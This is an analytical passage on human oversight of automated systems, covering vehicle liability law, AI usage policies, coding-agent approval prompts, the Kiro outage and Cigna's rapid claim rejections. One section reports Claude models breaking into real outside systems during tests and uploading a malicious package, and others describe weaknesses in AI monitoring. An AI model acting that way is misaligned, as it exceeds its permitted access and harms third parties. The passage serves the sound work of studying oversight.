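Its rules on evidence address the problem of missing data. Once an injured person has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant has shown that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

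Suppose a car's automation fails to brake, the car injures a pedestrian, and the manufacturer refuses to hand over the car's log. Under the directive, the court could presume a defect even if no independent researcher had recovered the data. The manufacturer would then have to prove that the car was safe, which would give it a reason to keep a complete record and disclose it.

The directive also keeps an older European rule that a manufacturer's liability to a victim is not reduced because someone else contributed to the harm. If a case like Benavides arose under this rule and the court found the car defective, the victims could claim all their compensation from the carmaker, even if the driver, like McGee, was mostly at fault. The carmaker could then try to recover part of it from the driver under national law. If the driver could not pay, the carmaker would bear the loss instead of the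 victims.

Injured drivers have less protection, because a court can reduce or refuse their compensation if their own fault contributed to the injury. A log of ignored warnings could therefore still count heavily against them. The directive focuses on manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it would do little to hold a hospital responsible for giving its radiologists too many scans to check. It also would not cover a company whose office agent deleted its only copy of a contract, because it excludes data used for professional purposes.

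### Recording who was driving

After a crash involving more advanced automation, the first question may be whether the person or the system was driving. United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane without the driver watching the road until the system signals them to take over. Such a car must record when the system switches on or off, when it signals the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation took effect in 2021 in countries that apply it, including members of the EU. The United States does not apply it and has no equivalent national requirement.

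When control changed hands matters as much as who had it at impact. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before McGee's crash, so a record of only the final moment would suggest that McGee alone had been driving. A record of when each event happened would show that the system had handed back control too late for him to stop. If a car had asked for help 30 seconds before a crash and the driver had stayed asleep, such a record would count against the driver.

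The regulation gives courts evidence for assigning liability to whoever had control, but it does not assign liability itself. That evidence would not have settled the dispute over McGee, because proof that Autopilot was on does not show whether Tesla did enough to keep him watching the road.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further. When a car the government has authorised as self-driving is under its system's control, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for most offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. An authorised company, often the manufacturer, is responsible instead. Regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation, and withholding safety information from them can be a crime. The Act also restricts the marketing of unauthorised cars as self-driving, which might reduce the confusion that Tesla's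 critics attribute to the name "Autopilot".

Of these laws, the British Act most clearly moves responsibility away from a person who has little control. Its immunity covers criminal offences, not compensation, and does not apply to partial automation. Compensation falls under an earlier law, which makes the insurer pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government has been aiming to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

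The person in the driver's seat must still be fit to drive and respond when the car signals them to take over. The immunity ends once the time allowed for the handover has passed. If the car crashes a few seconds later, the record of when it signaled could determine whether the driver is prosecuted.

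## Human sign-off on AI systems in company practice

AI developers use contracts to settle much of what the law leaves open about human oversight. Customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accept terms that forbid certain uses without a human reviewer and determine who pays if the AI causes a loss.

### Which uses need a human reviewer

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules of the three. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The rules cover advice to individuals and decisions about them in eleven areas, including medicine, law, credit, insurance, housing and employment. Before a customer acts on Claude's recommendation or passes it on, a qualified person with the authority to change it must "meaningfully review" it. That person needs the training or experience to evaluate such recommendations, and a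 licence if the law requires one for the work. The customer must also tell the individual that AI was involved.

A bank that used Claude to refuse a loan would therefore need a reviewer who understood lending and could approve the loan instead. But the policy sets no minimum for how long a review should take or what share of errors it should catch, so the bank could claim that a ten-second check was meaningful. Anthropic might never find out, because the review would probably take place in the bank's own software.

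Some decisions need no reviewer because they are entirely in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full or granting a public benefit. Paying only part of a claim still requires review. Reviewers can then spend their time on decisions where a mistake would hurt the patient or claimant most, since a wrongly paid claim mainly costs the insurer. Refusing a claim also becomes slower and more expensive to process than paying it, which gives insurers a small reason to pay.

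Anthropic requires more than a reviewer for machines that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, and the machine must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude. The equipment, or a controller that works independently of the model, must also enforce any limits on speed, force or dose. A speed limit can keep a robot arm from hurting anyone even when its supervisor looks away, but a loan applicant whom Claude wrongly rejects depends entirely on the reviewer.

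OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas "without human review". The areas are similar to Anthropic's but also include critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. Anyone who builds a tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence must involve a licensed professional. For other uses, OpenAI does not specify who should do the review or what it should involve. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is vaguer. It requires "human supervision" when automated decisions could seriously harm people's rights in areas such as healthcare and employment, but it does not require any particular kind of supervisor.

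The developers have safety reasons for these rules. In advice to businesses launching products with Claude, Anthropic says that its own safety features are "not failsafe" and calls its customers "a second line of defense". OpenAI places its rule under the principle that people should be able to make decisions about their own lives. A bank also knows things about its applicants and the local law that a model's developer does not, so it will often be what Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. That argument is weaker for errors that a bank employee cannot detect, and the developer usually knows more about how its model fails.

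Anthropic has changed both the scope of its rule and the party it names as responsible. An older policy required a professional to review content before it reached consumers, and made the customer's business "responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of that information". In 2025 Anthropic clarified that its requirements applied only to consumer-facing uses, not to dealings between businesses. The current rule is broader and would cover an employer that used Claude internally to rank job applicants. Under it, "the qualified person remains responsible" for what the customer delivers or decides.

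That sentence doesn't release the business from its own legal duties, and it can't by itself make a loan officer liable to a rejected applicant. It may have been meant to stop reviewers from treating their approval as a formality, but an employer could quote it in a disciplinary hearing against a reviewer who had thirty seconds per case. The reviewer could respond by citing the requirement that the review be meaningful, if anyone had recorded how much time the employer allowed.

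### Who bears the loss

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make a business that buys access to Claude responsible for evaluating the model's outputs and deciding where human review is appropriate. Anthropic agrees to defend the business against claims that its authorised use of Claude infringes intellectual property, but makes no such promise about claims from, for example, an injured patient or a wrongly rejected tenant.

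In return, the business promises to defend Anthropic if someone sues it because the business broke the usage policy, and to pay any judgment against Anthropic, with exceptions for matters such as Anthropic's own fraud or violations of law. If an insurer let Claude reject claims without the required review and a patient sued Anthropic, the insurer could end up paying for Anthropic's lawyers as well as its own. The rule on human review therefore gives customers a financial reason to check Claude's recommendations and also protects Anthropic when they don't.

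A customer can recover little of its own losses. Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses, including lost profits and data. If the company whose agent deleted its only copy of a contract had paid $12,000 in that period, it could recover at most $12,000, and probably nothing for the contract itself. A May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar 12-month limit, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The agreement also makes the customer "solely responsible" for how it uses the outputs.

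Individual subscribers have even less protection. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) limits what the company owes a user to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. For someone who pays $20 a month, the limit is $120.

Such limits are common in software contracts, and a developer could hardly charge $20 a month if it had to insure every decision its users made. The limits apply only as far as the law allows and do not bind people who never agreed to them, so a pedestrian hit by a robot could still sue the developer. But when the victim is the customer, the developer pays for only a small share of the errors that reviewers miss. As in the earlier model of a firm's incentives, this gives it less financial reason to help reviewers catch more errors, although it may still fear losing customers.

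The terms for agents give users even more responsibility. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what their agents do and for "oversight appropriate to the task", which includes setting limits and reviewing the agents' actions and messages. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), developers who build with Google's agents are "solely responsible" for what the agents do and must not automatically bypass any request for human confirmation. Anthropic makes consumers responsible for all of Claude's actions and tells them not to rely on those actions without independently confirming their accuracy.

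An agent that works for hours may take hundreds of actions, so a user who checked every one would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. Anthropic has tested how well users check these actions.

### What happens at an approval prompt

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix an error in a payment system. The agent can generally read the relevant files without asking (Mboizi, 2026, *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*). Before changing a file or running a command, it stops and asks for permission. The programmer looks at the proposed action and approves or rejects it. If approved, the agent carries out the action and continues until it needs permission again.

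This arrangement requires human approval at every point where the agent could do damage, so the programmer cannot start a large task and leave, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out. After dozens of harmless requests, the programmer may also stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

When Anthropic introduced an alternative to the prompts in 2026, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber reported company figures showing that users approved 93 per cent of them. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rates don't prove that users were careless.

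A test with commands known to be dangerous is much more informative. The technology site Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's test, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6 per cent). They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after answering 50 or more prompts. An automatic check stopped 937 of the same commands (89 per cent) and did not get worse as the session went on.

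The automatic check is part of "auto mode", in which software assesses each action before it runs and blocks those that look dangerous. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made this the default for individual subscribers and small teams, who can still switch back to manual prompts. Large companies on its Enterprise plan must turn it on themselves. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code starts prompting the user for approval again. Users may consider a prompt more carefully when it appears only after signs of trouble than when it is one of dozens of routine requests.

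Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because programmers who face fewer interruptions can give its agents more work. It reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more proposed code changes, although customers who chose it may have been more productive anyway. More work also gives agents more opportunities to cause harm, but at the test's catch rates this would cancel out only a small part of the improvement. If manual users faced 1,000 dangerous commands and auto mode users faced 1,250 because they do more work, about 864 would get past the manual users and 138 past the automatic check.

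Those catch rates may not hold outside the test. People might be more careful with their own company's database than with a test project, and the check might miss kinds of damage the test did not include. False alarms matter too, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is so large that the check would probably do better than most people at this task.

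Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes before it begins a task, and infers that programmers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the whole task and appears only once. Users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a simpler design, so the 39 per cent figure is not evidence that they would notice a dangerous plan.

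Restricting what the agent can do can also prevent damage without relying on the user's attention. A programmer can run Claude Code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its tools away from anything important. Anthropic describes this as safe but hard to maintain, because users must configure each new capability. Programmers who find both the prompts and the sandbox too much trouble can turn off the permission checks, as Grigorev had done before losing his database. Anthropic considers this unsafe in most situations. An approval system can therefore leave people unprotected if it annoys them enough that they turn it off.

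Some programmers now reserve their attention for actions that affect other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* profiles an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once. But when Kai has Claude Code review a colleague's work, he goes back to checking each review himself.

Anthropic measured how well people caught dangerous commands, found that they did badly, and replaced the approval prompts with an automatic check that worked better. A company that wanted users to keep clicking "approve" so that it could blame them would have had little reason to do this or to publish the result. But under Anthropic's consumer terms, subscribers are still responsible for every action Claude takes, including dangerous commands that the automatic check allowed and they never saw.

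### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service the previous December. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. An Amazon employee told the newspaper that the engineers had not intervened while the agent worked and that the result was foreseeable.

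Amazon published a reply that blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. It said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence, saying the same thing could have happened with any other tool or a manual change. It also stressed that the interruption affected only the service customers use to track their spending, and only in one region.

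Amazon both used Kiro and sold it to other companies, so blaming its engineer's permissions also defended its product. Its explanation could still be correct, since an agent cannot delete the environment through an account that lacks permission to do so. The newspaper's version could also be correct, because an agent's bad decision and an overly powerful account can together cause an accident. Without Kiro's log, outsiders cannot tell whether the engineer saw the planned deletion in advance or had a realistic chance to stop it.

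"User error" also leaves open which user made the error. The engineer may have chosen to rely on Kiro, but a company decides how its employees get access to live systems and whether one person can change them alone. Amazon in effect acknowledged this by introducing mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which requires a second person to agree. That may prevent similar accidents, although a colleague who approves requests all day could develop the same habits as the users in Anthropic's test.

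### Cigna's one-second rejections

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. PxDx compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it. If they did not match, a Cigna doctor signed a rejection. Internal records showed that the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

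At that rate, 300,000 rejections take about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Even conscientious doctors could not have done a medical review of each claim in the time they spent.

Cigna disputed the report. It described PxDx as simple sorting software, not AI, that helped it pay doctors faster for routine tests and procedures. It also pointed out that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. Matching two codes takes little thought, and if Cigna's list was right, a longer look might have changed few decisions. But patients could still receive a bill for a test they expected their insurance to cover. Insurance rules in many states also expect a doctor to consider the patient's case before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds. If the doctors added nothing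 to the software's decision, their signatures served mainly to make it look as if a doctor had considered the case.

Patients sued Cigna in several cases. In one, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, the patients argued that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that signing rejections in bulk did not count as one. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed part of the case but let the rest continue. The ruling did not decide whether Cigna had wrongly rejected anyone's insurance claim.

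The case doesn't fit the usual pattern of a moral crumple zone, because the patients sued the company even though the doctors' names were on the rejections. The records also helped draw attention to Cigna, since an average review time of 1.2 seconds across hundreds of thousands of claims looks like company policy rather than one doctor's negligence. If Cigna had recorded only who signed each rejection, the records would have shown much less about how it expected its doctors to work.

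An insurer that used Claude to reject claims today would have to provide a meaningful review under Anthropic's policy, and a 1.2-second review would surely be too short. But Anthropic exempts software that applies "a fixed rule, formula, or algorithm" without the model judging the individual. An insurer could argue that this exemption covers matching codes against a list, though a patient with an unexpected bill has the same problem whether the software used judgment or a list.

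### AI companies watching their own models

AI developers also oversee their own models, and during tests they are often the only ones who can. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

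Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. But the models could not have reached the outside systems if the people who set up the tests had kept them off the internet. As with Kiro, restricting access would have prevented the harm whatever the AI decided. Training models to notice when a target is real would add a second safeguard in case someone makes the same mistake again.

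Anthropic's disclosure dates do not show how soon anyone noticed the incidents. An alert that reaches a person within a minute might let them disconnect a model before it does more damage, while a review of old logs can only help the company notify the victims and fix its tests. The owners of the outside systems had not agreed to take part in the tests and had no say in how closely Anthropic monitored them.

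In October, the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

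Harm can therefore be low even when oversight is weak, if the system is not yet capable of much worse. A good safety record is thus less reassuring when a company is about to release a more capable model. METR's review also shows the value of giving outsiders access to a company's unpublished evidence. Anthropic deserves some credit for providing it, since METR could not have made this criticism without it.

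### The results companies don't publish

None of the usage policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google requires customers to measure how many errors their human reviewers catch or to publish the harms that get past them. A hospital or an insurer can therefore comply by having a person review the AI's recommendations, even if that person catches no errors. Kroll and colleagues warn that AI companies often adopt "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", procedures that nobody has shown to make a system safer. Human review under these policies could be such a ritual in some workplaces, though it could be a valuable safeguard in others.

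Companies have understandable reasons to keep their results private. Medical and financial records are confidential, and a bank that published its reviewers' mistakes would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue it. The suppliers of truck cameras refused to score collisions for a similar reason. As a result, the public learns about oversight mostly from leaks and lawsuits, which tend to reveal failures, and from voluntary disclosures, which tend to make the company look good.

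Anthropic's test of approval prompts is unusually informative, but even it measured how many dangerous commands people stopped, not how much damage Claude Code's users suffered. Finding out whether auto mode has made them safer would require comparing serious incidents per million commands under auto mode and under approval prompts, for similar users and tasks. In Cigna's case, the share of the 300,000 rejections that were wrong is unknown. It can't be worked out from successful appeals, because many people will pay a small bill rather than contest it. Independent doctors could estimate the share by examining a random sample of all the rejected claims.

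## Criteria for telling protective oversight from blame assignment

A company could show whether its oversight is protective by publishing how many errors its overseers caught and how many harms got past them. Few companies do, so employers, regulators and overseers need other signs. The eight criteria below are a new synthesis of the evidence in the earlier sections, and nobody has tested whether oversight arrangements that meet them lead to less harm.

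1. A signal arrives early enough for someone to act on it.
2. The overseer has the authority, information and time to act.
3. The company measures the catch rate.
4. Someone reviews the records routinely, before any harm.
5. The record covers the system and the company as well as the person.
6. The person under observation, investigators and victims can get the data.
7. Findings lead to coaching and redesign, not only discipline.
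8. Liability follows control.

### Whether the overseer can stop a harm

Timing was a central problem when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but spent the next four seconds misclassifying her, at one point as another vehicle. It first warned the human operator 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. A camera was recording the operator, who had looked down about six seconds before impact, but it gave no alert. It could have sounded one two seconds after the operator looked down, leaving about four seconds to look up and brake.

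An early warning also needs a fast response. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the agent for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring the whole interval from the agent's action until someone fixes the problem.

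Some overseers get a timely signal but cannot use it. Cigna's doctors could approve a claim but spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and the captain of the USS *John S. McCain* could choose the steering mode without knowing what it would do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the median review time with the time available, and checking decision records for missing information. Overseers can also have formal authority that they cannot exercise in practice. Kasneci and Kasneci add that overseers need protection within their organisation, since a reviewer who expects a reprimand for halting a profitable system may let it run.

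A company should measure how often its reviewers catch errors. In the case of Claude Code, Anthropic's test with dangerous commands revealed far more about safety than users' high approval rate did. An easier sign to check is how often reviewers overrule the system. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an operator who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing it. That inference holds only with enough cases. If 1 output in 1,000 is wrong, a batch of 200 has an 82 per cent chance of containing no errors, and a careful reviewer would have nothing to overrule.

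### Whether anyone uses the record before a harm

Federal investigators found that Uber's managers could review footage of their operators afterwards but rarely did. In the NIOSH study of company vehicles, by contrast, supervisors used the videos to coach drivers, and risky driving fell further than at sites that had only the cameras.

A company does not have to read everything it records. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them after further automated filtering. This may be enough while serious problems are rare. But if an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed a person's attention, reviewing them at that rate would take almost two years. Reviewers would presumably speed up in an emergency, but the company would need to know by how much.

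Review protects people only if something changes afterwards. Grigorev added deletion protection after losing his database, and the US Navy decided to replace the touchscreen controls on its destroyers. If a company only dismisses the overseer who missed an error, the next one will face the same system and may miss the same error. Reckless conduct can still deserve discipline, but routine punishment discourages people from reporting near misses.

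### Whether the record reaches the people with control

If a log records only who approved an action, that person will look like the cause of whatever followed. Cigna's records and the evidence in the Benavides trial mattered for this reason, because the records showed how quickly Cigna's doctors reviewed claims and the jury heard what Tesla knew. A full record would include the system's output, when it gave warnings, the workload the company set, and what managers already knew about the system's failures.

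People also need to be able to obtain the record. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), an investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, a system that tracks drivers' eyes and lets them take their hands off the wheel on some roads. In San Antonio, a Ford hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed its driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit a stopped car and pushed it into another, killing both drivers. No braking by the driver or the car was recorded before either impact.

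American law does not require carmakers to record how partial automation behaved before a crash. The NTSB found that, as a result, critical information about these crashes is inconsistent and inaccessible to police, investigators, regulators and even carmakers. The driver overseeing the automation also needs access to these records, to use them as evidence that a warning came too late.

Liability follows control when those who could most easily have prevented a harm pay for it. This happened only partly in Tempe, where prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. Chiodo and colleagues write that civil liability also fell on the operator. This is overstated, because Uber settled with some of the pedestrian's relatives within weeks. The terms were private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the settlement was large enough to give Uber a strong reason to improve its oversight.

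The eight criteria do not carry equal weight. A record can help someone stop an error in progress only if there is an early signal and an overseer who can act on it. It can help a company prevent the next error only if the company reviews it routinely and then makes changes. Oversight that does neither is blame assignment, however complete the record. What the record covers, who can see it and who pays mostly determine whether blame reaches the right people, but they also affect safety by changing what companies have a reason to fix.

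### How the criteria compare with published accounts

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has four things:

- **Causal power:** the ability to change the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do.
- **Self-control:** the ability to decide on an action and carry it out.
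- **Fitting intentions:** the wish to reduce the risk.

A broken stop button gives an overseer no causal power. Sterz and colleagues call it a "pseudo-option". Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars may lack self-control because the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. A racist who oversees university admissions may have power, knowledge and self-control, but would use them to do harm.

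Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible. They therefore summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, a company cannot fairly blame an overseer for missing an error the overseer had no means of noticing or stopping.

Their definition requires "sufficient" knowledge, which is hard to judge in advance. An auditor might have concluded that the doctors in Pakistan knew enough after their AI course, yet flawed suggestions still misled them. Measuring an overseer's catch rate can show whether their knowledge is sufficient for the errors that actually occur.

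Sterz and colleagues think that accountability can help or hinder an overseer. People who expect to explain their decisions may pay more attention. But if they must file a report every time they overrule the system, they may stop overruling it. An employer could reduce this problem by also asking for the reasons behind a random sample of approvals.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses research on job design to build on the same four conditions. It accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

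Gaube and colleagues consider the organisation as well as the individual overseer. They distinguish real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. Real-time oversight means correcting single outputs before they cause harm, systemic oversight means looking for patterns and retraining or redesigning the system in response, and compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts. The first two correspond closely to the two ways in which a record can prevent harm. They also developed a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that the division of responsibility between two overseers could become unclear. They leave open how to evaluate whether oversight works.

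Chiodo and colleagues classify oversight arrangements by how much a person's answers can change the result. They model the machine as a program that can pause and consult an "oracle", here a human. A question to the human is a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs, leaving aside the option of stopping the machine altogether.

| Type of arrangement | Real queries | What the person can do | Mathematical equivalent |
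|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Let the machine continue or stop it | Total function |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Give an answer that becomes the output | Many-one reduction |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | Shape the result along the way | Turing reduction |

They favour involved interaction because it gives the person the most influence and reveals more of what the machine is doing. For example, a person can answer 20 yes-or-no questions, but could hardly choose from a list of the 2²⁰ (about a million) results that those answers distinguish. But the more steps the person and machine take together, the harder it becomes to trace a bad result to either of them.

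Giving people more influence over an AI system does not guarantee more safety. A coding agent that asks for approval dozens of times and changes course after a refusal would count as involved interaction, yet people stopped few of its dangerous commands. In the drone experiment, where the software's restrictions were almost always right, people made the best decisions when they could only accept or reject a single action, which is close to trivial monitoring.

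The eight criteria add to these accounts by requiring a measured result and by covering what happens to the record after a harm, who can obtain it, and who pays for the damage. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave liability out of their analysis. The criteria cover the overseer's state of mind less well, so they could miss a tired or hostile reviewer unless the problem showed up in the catch rate.

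### How to measure a catch rate

Seeded error tests are already routine in some jobs. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American airport screeners see fake weapons projected onto their X-ray images, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for the staff who review flagged agent activity inside AI companies. Anthropic's test of approval prompts involved people supervising a coding agent, not internal safety reviewers.

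Suppose a bank plants 50 errors among the loan recommendations that its reviewers check, and they catch 15. The catch rate is 15 out of 50, or 30 per cent. Another 50 errors would probably produce a slightly different figure, so the bank also needs an interval that reflects the uncertainty. One common choice is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.3 and n = 50, the formula gives 0.314 ± 0.123, or roughly 19 to 44 per cent. If the reviewers had caught 60 of 200 errors, the rate would be the same but the interval would narrow to between 24 and 37 per cent.

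Even from the smaller test, the bank could conclude that its reviewers probably miss more than half of such errors. The test would be less useful for measuring improvement. If the bank halved the reviewers' workload and they then caught 25 of 50 new errors, the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 37 percentage points. These calculations assume that the errors are independent. If one reviewer handled all 50, the result would mainly reflect that reviewer's performance, and if all 50 were versions of the same mistake, the test would measure only whether people notice that mistake.

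The bank must also count false alarms, because reviewers who rejected 30 per cent of all recommendations at random would catch about 30 per cent of the planted errors. It could borrow the design of *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems that review scientific papers. For each paper, the study uses a clean copy to measure false alarms and three copies with up to four planted errors each. The errors range from subtle to blatant, and spreading them out makes each copy more like a real paper.

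The kind of errors the bank plants also matters. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, which suggests that adding a second reviewer who misses different errors can help a great deal. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. If people also tend to miss omissions, a bank that planted only wrong figures would overestimate its reviewers, because it would never test whether they notice a missing document.

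If the bank planted 1 error in every 100 recommendations, it would need 5,000 recommendations to include 50 errors. A denser test would be quicker. Pistillo and colleagues think seeded tests probably overstate real detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so a low catch rate is more convincing than a high one. The bank must also withdraw every planted error before it affects an applicant, whether or not a reviewer has caught it.

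Real errors provide a check on these results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track random samples of AI-generated work and record whether a person reviewed each item, what defects were found, how serious they were and how long they took to find. If reviewed work had as many serious defects as unreviewed work, the review would look ineffective, unless the company had sent its riskiest work for review.

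### Two thought tests

When a company's reasons for keeping an oversight tool are unclear, it can help to ask whether the company would keep the tool if nobody could use the record in court, and whether it would keep the tool if it stored nothing.

The question about court excludes much of oversight's value for shifting blame and leaves its value for safety. In the earlier liability model, a firm would drop the weak overseer and keep the effective one if its share of the loss stayed the same. A fleet would also have a reason to keep its cameras if it used them to coach drivers every week, but would have little use for them if it watched the videos only after a crash.

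European vehicle rules come close to applying a data-storage test to drowsiness and distraction warnings. These systems must work without continuous recording, delete their data immediately after processing, and keep it from third parties. A system that follows these rules can alert a driver without leaving a record that an employer or a court could use against them.

The camera in Uber's car gave no warnings, so without storage it would have done nothing. Video coaching also needs storage, because supervisors must have recordings to show their drivers, yet it is one of the better-supported forms of protective oversight. A tool that needs storage can therefore still be protective, but only through what people do with its recordings.

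Both questions concern motives, not effects, so the answers can mislead. For example, a company might keep a useless tool because its insurer offers a discount. If the answers look suspicious, the next step is to ask the company for its catch rate.

### Four tools compared

The table applies the criteria to the camera in Uber's test cars in 2018, the driver monitoring system (DMS) in the Fords that crashed in 2024, the video coaching in the NIOSH study, and the approval prompts in Claude Code. "Unknown" marks gaps in the available evidence.

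| Criterion | Uber's inward camera | Ford's DMS | Video coaching of drivers | Coding-agent approval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early signal | No, it only recorded | Partly, because brief glances at the road reset the alert timer | Too late for the event on video, but in time for later drives | Yes, before the action |
| Authority, information and time | Operator could brake, but the car gave 0.2 seconds' warning | Driver could always brake or steer, but might get no alert when distracted | Drivers control their habits but often not their schedules | Users can refuse, but may face dozens of requests |
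| Measured catch rate | Unknown | Unknown | No, but risky driving fell compared with a control group | Yes, 13.6% in Anthropic's test |
| Routine review | Rare | Unknown | Yes, weekly for drivers with serious events | Unknown |
| Covers system and company | Camera covered the operator; other data covered the car | Inconsistent | Driver and road, but not company decisions | Unknown |
| Access to data | Investigators had it; operator's and family's access unknown | Often out of reach, even for investigators | Drivers saw videos in coaching; victims' access unknown | Unknown |
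| Coaching and redesign | Redesign after the death; earlier coaching unknown | Investigators recommended changes; Ford's response unknown | Coaching yes; punishment unknown | Yes, an automatic check is now the default for many users |
| Liability follows control | Doubtful, since only the operator faced charges | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly no, since consumer terms make users responsible |

Uber's camera comes closest to pure blame assignment. It gave no warning, managers rarely reviewed the footage, and police published some of it within days of the crash. Uber later added a system that alerted inattentive operators in real time, so a camera in the same position could have been protective from the start.

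Ford's system is meant to prevent crashes, but NTSB found two serious gaps in it. A driver could look away repeatedly without an alert by glancing briefly at the road. The camera also could not distinguish between watching the road and looking at a phone held in front of it. As with Tesla's steering-wheel sensor, a driver could satisfy the system without paying attention. NTSB has recommended changes to BlueCruise to improve drivers' attention and reduce speeding.

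Of the four, video coaching has the best evidence of protection, although the NIOSH study measured risky driving, not crashes. The approval prompts did worse than their timing and the user's power to refuse would suggest. Mitchell and colleagues argue that some live supervision of agents is necessary because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. The automatic check that has replaced many of the prompts also works live, but it doesn't depend on a tired user.

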